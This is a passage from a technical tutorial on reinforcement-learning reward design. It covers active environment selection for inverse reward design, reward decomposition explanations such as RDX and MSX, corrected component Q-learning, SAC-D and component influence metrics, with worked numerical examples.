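2. The program infers a range of possible intended rewards, as in inverse reward design, and represents it with 500 sampled sets of weights.
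3. It draws 64 environments at random from a large collection and estimates how much the designer's answer in each would narrow that range.
4. It shows the designer the most informative one. The designer revises the reward to work in every environment so far, or writes one for the new environment alone, and the process repeats.

The score for an environment *M* is its expected information gain,

*f*(*M*) = H(now) − average H(after the designer's answer for *M*),

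where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose the first park map has left *g* equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 10, and the designer's answer will show only which route is right. On a map where one route crosses 6 dirt cells and the other crosses 1 grass cell, the right route changes at *g* = 6, so the answer cuts the range almost in half and provides about 1 bit of information. On the map with 2 grass cells, the right route changes at 3, near one end of the range, so the answer provides only 0.67 bits, and repeating the original map provides none.

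The method tends to find failures, even though it doesn't search for them directly. With the written penalty of 8, the robot takes the dirt route on the one-cell map. This is a mistake if the intended penalty is below 6, which has a 53% probability. On the two-cell map, the probability of a mistake is 18%.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones, with six reward weights to set. They compared the environments it proposed with random ones and with the "hardest" ones, where the obstacles stood closest to the car. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to lower regret on unseen roads than either alternative. Some of them looked easy, including a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash.

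The researchers then had 14 robotics experts from their own institution design rewards over four rounds with each method. There was no true reward to compare with, so they counted violations such as collisions, speeding and leaving the track on unseen roads. Rewards designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average, though the researchers report no significance test for this comparison. The experts also rated the car's behaviour as worse in the proposed environments than in the "hardest" ones. In several of the proposed environments, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which broke no rules but is something a designer would want to fix.

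The study did not include designers who picked their own test environments, so it can't show how much the program improves on an expert's judgement. The method also needs a simulator whose environments cover the conditions the robot will meet. For example, the program can't propose a wet road if the collection has none. Each proposal took four minutes to compute even for this simple car, because the program has to plan a route for every sampled reward in every candidate environment.

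### When a needed feature is missing

All three methods infer weights for features that someone has already listed. If the list leaves out something that matters, no choice of weights can add it.

Inverse reward design still helps if the measurements capture what the designer left out. In Lavaland, lava had no label, but its 50 measurements differed from those of dirt and grass. Every method did worse when a classifier trained only on familiar terrain first labeled each cell, because it could label lava as a target, and the robot has no reason to be cautious about a cell labeled as familiar terrain.

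When each environment has its own reward, a missing feature can go unnoticed. Suppose the robot arm had no feature for the vase, and the vase stood beside the person in one environment. The designer could protect the vase there by raising the weight for keeping away from the person. That reward would pass the test in that environment, but the program would treat it as evidence of how much keeping away from the person matters, and the arm might still hit a vase that stands elsewhere. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) shows this kind of error in a robot that learns from demonstrations. People tried to teach the robot to stay away from their bodies, but it had no feature for that and learned to stay away from a laptop instead.

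He and Dragan's method gives the designer a better chance of noticing a missing feature, since a proposed environment may reveal a fault that no weights can fix. The designer can then add a feature, and the program reinterprets all the earlier rewards using the longer list. But the program chooses environments to settle the weights of known features, so it will show one that depends on an unknown feature only by luck. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) addresses missing features more directly. Its robot checks whether its existing features can explain a person's correction and, if they can't, asks the person to teach it a new one.

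### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent successors mostly ask people for choices or demonstrations instead of weights. The closest to He and Dragan's method is *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), developed for robots such as delivery vehicles. The program samples several possible sets of weights and computes the best route under each. It then alters the environment, for instance by turning grass into gravel, to find the most informative pair of routes to compare. The person only has to say which route is better. In simulations and a user study, *CRED* learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods did, and participants reported less mental workload.

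In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for listed features that a person's demonstrations have left unclear. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than with no guidance or after only watching the robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about preferences. Both methods assume that the relevant feature is already on the list.

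Other work keeps the written reward but relaxes the assumption that it works where the designer tested it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction to the written reward. The method compares trajectories from an agent trained on the current reward with those from an existing policy. Where the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction mainly lowers the reward for the worse trajectory. This repaired rewards that had led to very poor behaviour, and it needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a program supplied the preferences. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends worst-case planning to training, so that the policy performs acceptably over a range of plausible rewards.

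*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) also automates listing the features. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what people might care about and which of those things the robot can measure. The program then sets the weights from comparisons between imagined outcomes, each a set of feature totals drawn from a plausible range. Because these outcomes aren't tied to a particular environment, the comparisons can cover trade-offs that would never arise in a designer's test case. Measured by TAC, the resulting rewards agreed with the intended ones better than rewards that a language model wrote directly. The preferences again came from a formula or a language model, so the experiments don't show whether people could judge such abstract outcomes reliably.

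## Explaining a choice by splitting its value into components

When a trained agent does something odd, a designer can use *reward decomposition* to trace the behaviour to a reward component. The method replaces the single Q-value for each action with a separate one for each component.

### Why the parts add up

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of components and the agent follows a fixed policy. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the Q-value then splits in the same way as the reward:

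Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

= E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

E is the average over all trajectories that start with action a in state s and then follow the policy. The first line is the definition of a Q-value, and the second expresses the reward as a sum. The third follows from the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a constant such as a weight can move outside the average. The remaining average for each component is its *component Q-value*, Qᵢ.

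The table splits the two Q-values calculated for the maze in the first section into the goal reward, step penalties and wall penalties, with the weights included.

| First action | Goal | Steps | Wall | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 8.10 | −0.19 | 0 | 7.91 |
| Walk into the wall | 7.29 | −0.17 | −1 | 6.12 |

Apart from the wall penalty, the delay costs 0.81 on the goal and saves 0.02 on step penalties.

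The identity holds for any policy, as long as every component Q-value describes that same policy and uses the same discount factor. The wall component above counts the penalties on the route the agent takes, which it chose based on all three components. An agent trained only to avoid walls might take a different route, so its Q-values couldn't be used in this sum.

### From faster learning to explanation

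Researchers first split rewards into components to help agents learn. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward function. A central arbitrator added up the subagents' Q-values for each action and chose the action with the highest total.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate value function for each pellet, fruit and ghost. Each one depends on only a small part of the game, which makes it easier to learn. The program scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. It also relied on a good deal of built-in knowledge about the game, so the split doesn't account for the whole improvement.

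*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) explained an agent's choices by splitting their value into components. The agent collected fruit on a grid where lightning could strike and end the game. It used nine components, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that some of the algorithms designed for faster learning produce components unsuitable for explanation.

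### When each component picks its own next action

Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the reward it brings and the value of the best action in the next state. The hybrid reward architecture, in its basic form, does this separately for each component:

target for Q_c(s, a) = r_c + γ maxₐ′ Q_c(s′, a′)

Here c is the component, r_c is its reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum is a problem because the best next action for one component may not be the best for another, in which case each component's Q-value describes a different policy.

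In a small example from *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), an agent can head for goal 1, head for goal 2 or stay where it is, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose goal 1 is worth 10, goal 2 is worth 8 and γ is 0.9. The table shows each action's value as the goal 1 part plus the goal 2 part.

| Action | Each component picks its own next action | Both components use the same next action |
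|---|---|---|
| Head for goal 1 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Head for goal 2 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Stay | 9 + 7.2 = 16.2 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

In the middle column, the value of staying includes 9 for going to goal 1 on the next step and 7.2 for going to goal 2, although the agent can't do both. The sum, 16.2, is the highest total of any action, so the agent stays. It then faces the same choice at every step, so it keeps staying and never earns any reward.

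Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. In this example, an attractor arises whenever γ is above 10/18, or about 0.56. They prove that attractors can't occur if, for every component, no action is worse than losing a turn. Navigation tasks generally don't meet this condition, because a step towards one goal can be a step away from another. In their simplified Pac-Man experiments, the version with separate maxima became very unstable when they added noise. A version in which all components used the same next action performed about as well without noise and better with it.

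van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that summing separately optimised values generally doesn't lead to the best policy. They were willing to accept a good policy that was easier to learn. For an explanation the cost is higher, because a designer who reads "9 from goal 1 and 7.2 from goal 2" learns about two plans that the agent will not carry out. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, updated each component separately in this way to make the charts for their user studies, which a later section covers.

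Other algorithms avoid the inconsistency by using the same next action, or the same average over actions, for every component. The choice of action or average determines which policy the component values describe.

| What every component's update uses | Policy the parts describe | Do the parts add up? |
|---|---|---|
| The best next action for that component alone | A different one for each component | Not in general |
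| The average over all next actions, equally weighted | Random behaviour | Yes |
| The next action the agent really takes in training | The agent's behaviour while exploring | Yes |
| The next action with the highest total | The agent's behaviour once it stops exploring | Yes |

The second method worked well for van Seijen and colleagues, who also used it in Ms. Pac-Man. But a designer wants to know what the agent expects from its own behaviour, and random behaviour doesn't show this.

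The third method, which Russell and Zimdars recommended, is a version of the Sarsa algorithm. During training, an agent explores by making some random moves. Its Q-values near a cliff therefore include the risk of randomly stepping over the edge, even though that risk disappears when exploration stops. Juozapaitis and colleagues explain that reducing exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has to try inferior actions often enough to estimate their values. Explanations depend on those values because they compare the chosen action with a rejected one.

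### The corrected update

Juozapaitis and colleagues use the fourth method, which they adapted from an older algorithm for teams of agents. Each time the agent acts, the algorithm does the following:

1. It records the state s, the action a, the reward r_c from each component and the next state s′.
2. For every action available in s′, it adds up the component Q-values.
3. It picks the action with the highest total, a⁺ = arg maxₐ′ Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′).
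4. For each component, it calculates the target r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺). If the episode has ended, the target is just r_c.
5. It moves each component Q-value part of the way to its target: Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α × target. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1.

Step 3 is the correction. All components share a⁺, so they all describe the same future.

Adding step 5 over the components gives the ordinary Q-learning update for the total, as Laroche and colleagues prove for components that all use the full state. So an agent that stores its values in a table and starts from the same totals makes the same choices with or without the split.

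Suppose an agent in the two-goal example starts with the faulty estimates for staying, 9 and 7.2, and α is 1, so each update replaces the old value entirely. Staying has the highest total at first, so a⁺ is "stay" and each update multiplies both parts by 0.9. After five updates, the parts sum to 9.57, which is less than the 10 for goal 1. The sixth update therefore uses goal 1 as the next action and sets the parts to their correct values, 9 and 0.

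The convergence proof by Juozapaitis and colleagues deals with the same two phases. Early in learning, the best next action keeps changing, so the component updates don't pull towards fixed values and the usual proof for Q-learning doesn't apply. After a finite number of updates, they do pull towards fixed values, and each component Q-value then converges, with probability 1, to its value under the best policy. The conditions are the standard ones for Q-learning. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the learning rates must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

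When the goals tie, the explanation depends on an arbitrary choice between them. If both were worth 10, heading for either one would be optimal. The value of staying would total 9 either way, but it could split into 9 and 0 or into 0 and 9.

The proof covers only Q-values stored in a table. For larger problems, Juozapaitis and colleagues train neural networks to reduce the squared difference between each component Q-value and its target. The next section describes versions for agents that learn a separate policy network.

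### A test with known answers

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested three neural-network algorithms in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the true component Q-values. The reward components are cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), a monster and two treasures (+1 and +15). An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best route goes around a range of cliffs to the larger treasure.

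At intervals during training, the researchers calculated the exact component Q-values of the agent's current policy and compared them with the learned ones. They averaged the results over five runs. With the corrected update, the average error fell almost to zero and the agent found the best policy. The error stayed large under the hybrid reward architecture, and the agent never learned the task.

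The component Q-values showed the cause of the failure. The agent stopped in the cell directly below the larger treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. Going up would have ended the episode with 15 points. Pushing against the wall delays the treasure by one step, which lowers its value by only 0.15 at the researchers' discount factor of 0.99. But the total value of pushing also includes gold that the agent could still fetch if it turned back. The treasure and gold values came from two different trips, so adding them made waiting look better than either trip.

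The Sarsa version also found the best policy, with nearly zero error. The objection to Sarsa is sound in principle, but this experiment doesn't show that it matters much in practice. Cliffworld gives good evidence against separate maxima, although it is only one small grid.

### Comparing two actions

A *reward difference explanation* (RDX) answers the question "Why this action and not that one?" It subtracts the component Q-values of one action from those of another:

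Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Positive entries are reasons to prefer a₁, and negative entries are reasons to prefer a₂. The entries add up to the difference between the two Q-values, with any weights already included in the components.

Suppose a lander can take action A or action B, with these values:

| | Goal | Crash | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 12 | −4 | −3 | 5 |
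| Action B | 8 | −1 | −5 | 2 |
| RDX (A − B) | +4 | −3 | +2 | +3 |

The agent chooses A, which does better than B on the goal and on fuel but has a higher expected crash penalty. Fuel is a reason to choose A because B would use more, but a designer who reads only the row for A might overlook this because A's fuel value is negative.

With ten or more components, the full list becomes hard to take in. A *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX) shortens it to the components needed to justify the choice. Erwig and colleagues introduced a version with only the positive reasons, and Juozapaitis and colleagues added the negative ones. The definition has four parts:

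- The disadvantage d is the total size of the negative entries, d = Σ |Δ_c| over all c with Δ_c < 0.
- MSX⁺ is the smallest set of components whose entries add up to more than d.
- The just-insufficient advantage v is the sum of the entries in MSX⁺ minus the smallest of them.
- MSX⁻ is the smallest set of components whose disadvantages add up to more than v.

A program can find MSX⁺ by taking the positive entries from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d. If several sets of the same size qualify, the one with the largest sum takes priority.

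In the example, the disadvantage d is 3. The goal entry is 4, which outweighs d on its own, so MSX⁺ contains only the goal. Removing that one member leaves v = 0. The crash entry has size 3, which exceeds v, so MSX⁻ contains the crash component. The short explanation is that the agent prefers A because the extra progress towards the goal outweighs the extra crash penalty.

MSX⁻ is more useful when MSX⁺ has several members. Suppose A's crash value were −6, so that the differences were +4 for goal, −5 for crash and +2 for fuel. Then d is 5, which is more than the goal advantage alone, so MSX⁺ contains both goal and fuel, which total 6. Removing fuel, the smaller of the two, leaves v at 4. The crash disadvantage of 5 exceeds this, which shows why the agent needs both reasons to prefer A.

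When one action is at least as good as the other on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty. This is a special case, because their inequality for MSX⁺, taken literally, would still require one component.

These explanations can be very short. In the fruit-collecting grid, Erwig and colleagues compared all pairs of actions under the best policy and found that one component was enough in the vast majority of cases. For example, when they compared moving right with moving left, a single fruit contributed 0.14, which outweighed the total disadvantages of about 0.12. An earlier method by Khan and colleagues (2009) usually needed more reasons because the explanation had to prove that an action was better than all the alternatives at once.

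A short list can also mislead. If the differences are +4, +4 and −3, either positive component is enough to outweigh the −3, and the tie-breaking rule picks one of them by name. A designer who sees only that component might remove it and be surprised that the agent's choice doesn't change. Looking at the full RDX before editing the reward is safer.

### What the breakdown revealed in Lunar Lander

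Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained agents on Lunar Lander, where four of the eight components are shaping rewards. The agents trained with the corrected update landed consistently. The researchers expected avoiding a crash to matter most when they compared firing the main engine with doing nothing near the landing pad, but the MSX consisted of two shaping rewards, for speed and for distance from the pad. Shaping rewards also decided most of the agent's other choices.

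Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every complete trajectory from a given state, so its entry in any RDX should be zero and it should never determine a choice. A large entry means that the shaping reward is changing which action is better or that the agent's estimates are wrong.

The breakdown exposed an error of the second kind in the agent trained with the hybrid reward architecture. Some components that can only subtract points, such as the speed penalty, had large positive Q-values. The researchers traced this to Adam, a common method for adjusting a network's weights, which had pushed some estimates slightly above zero early in training. Later updates built on those estimates and made the error larger. A correct total Q-value can be positive or negative, so the mistake would not have been visible from the total alone.

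In these case studies, the researchers inspected their own agents. The studies show that splitting value into components can reveal faults, but they don't measure how often another designer would spot them.

### How far a weight can change

A designer can also use an RDX to estimate how much a weight would have to change before the agent made a different choice. If D is the total difference between two actions and Δ_c is the entry for one component, multiplying that component's weight by k makes the actions equal when

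D + (k − 1)Δ_c = 0, so k = 1 − D/Δ_c.

In the original lander example, D is 3.

| Component | Entry | Value of k at which A and B tie | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +4 | 0.25 | B is better if the goal weight falls below a quarter of its present value |
| Crash | −3 | 2 | B is better if the crash weight more than doubles |
| Fuel | +2 | −0.5 | No positive fuel weight makes B better |

A designer who thinks the agent should have chosen B can see from the table that raising the fuel cost would not help, but roughly doubling the crash penalty might. This estimate requires no further training, because the weights multiply component Q-values that the agent has already learned.

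However, the estimate holds the policy fixed, and retraining changes the policy. Suppose the designer raises the crash weight to slightly more than double its original value. The retrained agent might choose A and then descend more slowly, burning more fuel but crashing less often. If A's crash value were then −2 instead of −8 and its fuel value −5 instead of −3, its total would be about 5. B's total under the new weight is about 1, so the agent would still choose A if retraining left B's total unchanged.

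If the designer can check every state and the component Q-values are exact, the fixed-policy calculation shows whether the current policy is still optimal under the new weights. By the policy improvement theorem, it is optimal exactly when no action overtakes the agent's current choice in any state. If an action does overtake it, the new optimal policy won't necessarily take that action. For large tasks, a designer can check only a sample of states and has to use estimated values, so the thresholds are a guide to which change to try first.

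*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) separates weights from component values in the same way to judge players' decisions. Its component values come from a dataset of observed play, so applying new weights would revalue each action as if the players still behaved as before.

An RDX also doesn't show when the agent expects each reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) illustrates this with a choice between coins and a treasure chest, and splits the Q-value by time step instead. For the lander, that would show whether the expected crash penalty comes from the next second or from the final touchdown, which might need different fixes.

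A designer with a simulator can split the value by component and by time step without retraining the agent. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) run the trained policy forward from a chosen state and action and record each component's reward at each step. Because all the rewards come from the same simulated run, the parts always add up to the total. If the environment involves chance, the designer would need to average many runs. The result is also only as accurate as the simulator.

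### When the reward does not come in parts

Designers who write a reward as a sum already have its components. They only need to change the code so that it returns them separately, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for eight standard environments without changing the total reward. But sometimes the designer has only a single number, such as the score in a video game, and a program has to learn how to split it.

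Any reward can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, so components that add up to the total do not necessarily explain a choice. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent gets 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for touching a monster. Splitting the total reward r into r/2 and r/2, or into r and 0, is arithmetically correct but useless as an explanation.

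Their method looks for parts that each depend on few features of the state, while requiring each part to use something that the others don't. In the grid, the features are the coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure. A network predicts the parts r₁, r₂ and so on, and each part i has a mask, a list of numbers mᵢₗ between 0 and 1 that controls how much it can use feature l. One version of the training objective is to minimise

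A(r − Σᵢ rᵢ)² + B Σᵢ log(Σₗ mᵢₗ) − C Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ log(Σₗ max(0, mᵢₗ − mⱼₗ)),

where A, B and C are positive constants.

- The first term makes the parts add up to the observed reward.
- The second favours parts that use few features.
- The third favours parts that use different features.

Splitting the reward into halves fails on the third term, because both halves use all six coordinates. Splitting it into r and 0 also fails on this term, because the 0 part uses no coordinates that the r part doesn't. In the intended split, each part uses four coordinates: one uses the agent's and the monster's, and the other uses the agent's and the treasure's.

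Lin and colleagues trained the network on the total reward alone and compared its predictions with the true parts.

| What happens | True treasure and monster rewards | Predicted parts | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the treasure | 2 and 0 | 1.85 and 0.13 | 2 |
| Touches the monster | 0 and −2 | −0.14 and −1.86 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0.11 and −0.15 | 0 |
| Both at once | 2 and −2 | 1.92 and −1.84 | 0 |

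The last two rows have the same total, but the learned parts tell them apart.

The separation was less clean in Atari games. In Gopher, the agent gets 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. In two examples of a catch, the part that mostly tracked holes received 0.21 and 0.24, more than it received for filling a hole. A designer could conclude from those numbers that the agent expected to fill holes when it was chasing gophers.

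Learned parts also don't have names, so Lin and colleagues interpreted them by mapping which areas of the screen affected each one. They computed the component Q-values using the next action with the highest total, so those parts do describe a single policy. They evaluated the method mainly on learning speed, and it learned faster than two other algorithms on the games they chose. They didn't test whether the parts helped people understand an agent.

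Learning the split and the policy together can also be unstable. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a poor split makes the policy harder to learn, while a poor policy produces uninformative data for improving the split. Lin and colleagues saw some of this instability early in training, when their agents did worse than the alternatives because the learned parts were still noisy. Lu and colleagues gave their agents the true reward components instead and focused on finding which state features each component depends on.

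## Adding component values to a deep learning agent and measuring influence

The corrected update in the previous section adds up the component Q-values for each available action and picks the action with the highest total. This works when the agent has only a few actions, such as the four moves on a grid. A robot that sets the torque of each joint has infinitely many, so it can't compare them one by one. Agents for such tasks usually use a separate neural network to pick the action. MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI developed a way to give these agents component Q-values and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2022.

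### Actor and critic

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the standard design, known as *actor-critic*. The *actor* is a network that serves as the policy. The *critic* is a second network that estimates the Q-value of an action under the actor's current policy. As the two train together, the critic adjusts its estimates to fit the rewards received, and the actor shifts towards actions with higher estimates.

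In many of these algorithms, the actor follows the slope of the Q-value. If pushing a little harder with one leg would raise the Q-value, the actor learns to do so. An action usually consists of several numbers, and the *gradient* is the list of slopes, one for each number.

An ordinary critic has one output, the total Q-value. MacGlashan and colleagues change this in three steps:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component.
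2. Apply the algorithm's usual update to each output, with that component's reward in place of the total reward.
3. Before improving the actor, multiply each output by its component weight and add up the results to recover the total Q-value.

Suppose a lander loses 0.3 points for fuel on a step, and the critic's estimates for the next action are 50 for landing and −6 for fuel. At γ = 0.99, the new targets are 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 for landing and −0.3 + 0.99 × (−6) = −6.24 for fuel. They add up to 43.26, the same target that an ordinary critic would have with the total reward of −0.3 and the total estimate of 44.

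Every component uses the next action the actor picks, so the outputs all describe the same policy. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of two-legged walking, had already corrected the hybrid reward architecture in this way for one actor-critic algorithm. The three-step recipe applies to many more, including algorithms whose actors aren't trained directly on the gradient of the Q-value.

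### From soft actor-critic to SAC-D

MacGlashan and colleagues applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for continuous actions, and called the result SAC-D. Two features of SAC needed special treatment, as did training a critic with many outputs.

SAC adds an *entropy bonus* to the reward, which pays the agent for keeping its behaviour varied so that it doesn't settle too early on one way of acting. SAC-D treats the bonus as one more component with its own critic output:

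rₘ₊₁ = −γα log π(a′|s′)

Here m is the number of ordinary components, π(a′|s′) is the probability density that the actor assigns to the next action, and α scales the bonus, which is larger for less likely actions. The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, which would turn the bonus into a penalty and contradicts the paper's own formula for SAC. This is probably a slip, but an implementation based on the pseudocode would need to correct it. Because the bonus is a separate component, it must be added to the designer's own components to get the agent's total Q-value.

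SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. An actor that searches for high Q-values tends to find actions whose values a critic overestimates, and using the lower estimate counteracts this. The plain method would take the lower estimate separately for each component, as in the third row of this example.

| | Goal | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 10 | −4 | 6 |
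| Critic 2 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Lower estimate for each component | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| All components from the critic with the lower total | 10 | −4 | 6 |

SAC would use a total of 6. Choosing the lower value for each component separately gives a total of 4, which is below both critics' estimates, and later updates build on that low value. SAC-D instead takes every component from the critic with the lower total, as in the last row, so its total matches SAC's.

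The remaining difficulty is that all the outputs share most of one network, so a change that improves the prediction of fuel costs can worsen the prediction of crashes. Ordinary training averages the changes that would help each component, so a component with very large errors can dominate. MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the average with Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad), a method developed for training one network on several tasks. CAGrad searches near the average for the change that gives the least-improved component the largest gain.

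In an example network with two shared parameters, the fuel prediction improves fastest when the parameters change in the direction (6, 0), and the crash prediction when they change in the direction (−1, 2). The dot product of a small step with each direction approximates how much the step improves that prediction.

| Step | Improvement in fuel prediction | Improvement in crash prediction |
|---|---|---|
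| Average: (2.5, 1) | 15 | −0.5 |
| CAGrad: about (1.9, 2.2) | 11.4 | 2.5 |

The average step makes the crash prediction slightly worse, while the CAGrad step improves both predictions. A setting called *c* limits how far the CAGrad step can differ from the average step. This example uses SAC-D's value of 0.5, which allows a difference of up to half the average step's length. CAGrad changes only how the critic learns its predictions, so the reward and its weights stay as the designer wrote them.

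### Does splitting the critic harm learning?

To find out, MacGlashan and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated control tasks: Lunar Lander, a two-legged walker on easy and difficult terrain, and five tasks with other bodies. They ran each algorithm ten times per task, using settings other researchers had published for SAC, and compared the final policies. The speeds in the table are for Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the walker on difficult terrain.

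| Algorithm | Final performance compared with SAC | Training steps per second | Hours per million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | | 174 | 1.6 |
| Plain recipe | Significantly worse overall | Not reported | |
| SAC-D without CAGrad | Similar or slightly worse on most tasks, much worse on Ant | 142 | 2.0 |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | Slightly better overall, with more variable scores | 26 | 10.7 |

The four-legged Ant rarely falls in a way that ends the episode, even before training. The agent's stored experience therefore contains few endings, and the critic makes large errors on them because all future rewards and penalties suddenly stop. If the critic predicts a single total, some of the error cancels out, since the agent loses future progress but also avoids future energy penalties. The errors don't cancel when the critic predicts each component separately, and their size destabilised training.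 When the researchers removed the endings from the task, SAC-D came much closer to SAC's performance. CAGrad also solved the problem by giving less weight to the components with the largest errors.

On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat SAC. Because one machine collected experience while another trained the networks, the slower algorithm would have had more fresh experience for each training step, which might have helped it. The researchers repeated the comparison with one training step per environment step, and SAC-D with CAGrad was still ahead after a million steps. They didn't claim that splitting the critic improves learning in general, and one task out of eight wouldn't support that claim.

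Seven of the eight tasks have two to four reward components, and Lunar Lander has nine if each leg is counted separately. The benchmark is therefore little guide to how well SAC-D would work with the rewards common in robotics, which have many components.

Training with CAGrad is almost seven times slower than training with SAC, because CAGrad solves a small optimisation problem at every step. SAC-D without CAGrad is only 18% slower than SAC. A designer could reasonably start without CAGrad and add it if one component's prediction errors are much larger than the others'.

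### Measuring influence

A component Q-value can be large whatever the agent does, so it doesn't show which component determines the action. To find that out, MacGlashan and colleagues define the *influence* of component i in state s as

I*ᵢ(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

Here π*(s) is the best action under the full reward, π*₋ᵢ(s) is the best action under the reward without component i, and the double bars denote the distance between them. Calculating this distance exactly would require training a new agent for every component, so the researchers make two approximations.

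The first keeps the current policy's Q-values and leaves component i out of the sum:

Q₋ᵢ(s, a) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼQⱼ(s, a)

Influence is then the distance between the action with the highest Q and the action with the highest Q₋ᵢ. Computing it requires no retraining, but it does require searching for both actions in every state.

The second approximation replaces each search with one small step uphill from the actor's present action, ā. The step is λ times the gradient of the Q-value, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The starting point ā is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves

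Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the action. Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, this is the same as λ‖wᵢ∇Qᵢ(s, ā)‖. In other words, the metric measures how steeply the component's own weighted value rises or falls as the action changes. Dividing by the sum over all components gives the *fractional influence*, from which λ drops out.

### A hopping robot, worked through

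Suppose a one-legged robot chooses how hard to push off, from 0 (no push) to 1 (full force). In its current state, the three component Q-values depend on the push *a* as follows, with weights included:

- staying upright: 80 − *a*
- forward progress: 8 − 15(*a* − 0.7)²
- energy: −2*a*

The total is highest at *a* = 0.6, where the three slopes of −1, 3 and −2 cancel.

| Component | Q-value at 0.6 | Best push without it | Change in push | Slope at 0.6 | Fractional influence |
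|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | 79.4 | 0.63 | 0.03 | −1 | 17% |
| Forward progress | 7.85 | 0 | 0.60 | 3 | 50% |
| Energy | −1.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | −2 | 33% |

Staying upright provides over 90% of the total value, yet leaving it out changes the push by only 0.03, because its value is between 79 and 80 whatever the robot does. Forward progress provides about a tenth as much value, but without it the robot wouldn't push at all.

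The last column ranks the components correctly but understates the influence of forward progress. The first approximation, which compares best actions, gives forward progress 0.60 of the 0.70 total change, or 86%. The second gives it only 50%. No component can have a fractional influence above half at an exact peak, because the slopes there cancel and so no single slope can be larger than all the others combined. With just two components, both would get 50%, however different their effects. Higher shares can still occur, because a learned action is rarely exactly at the peak and may be at the limit of its range.

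Like the weight estimates in the previous section, both approximations hold the policy fixed, so a component with low influence may not be safe to delete. An agent trained without the upright reward might learn to throw itself forward and fall, which would change its push by far more than 0.03. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report testing how closely the metric matches the full definition. That would have required retraining the agent with each component removed in turn.

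### Which measure to use, and what to log

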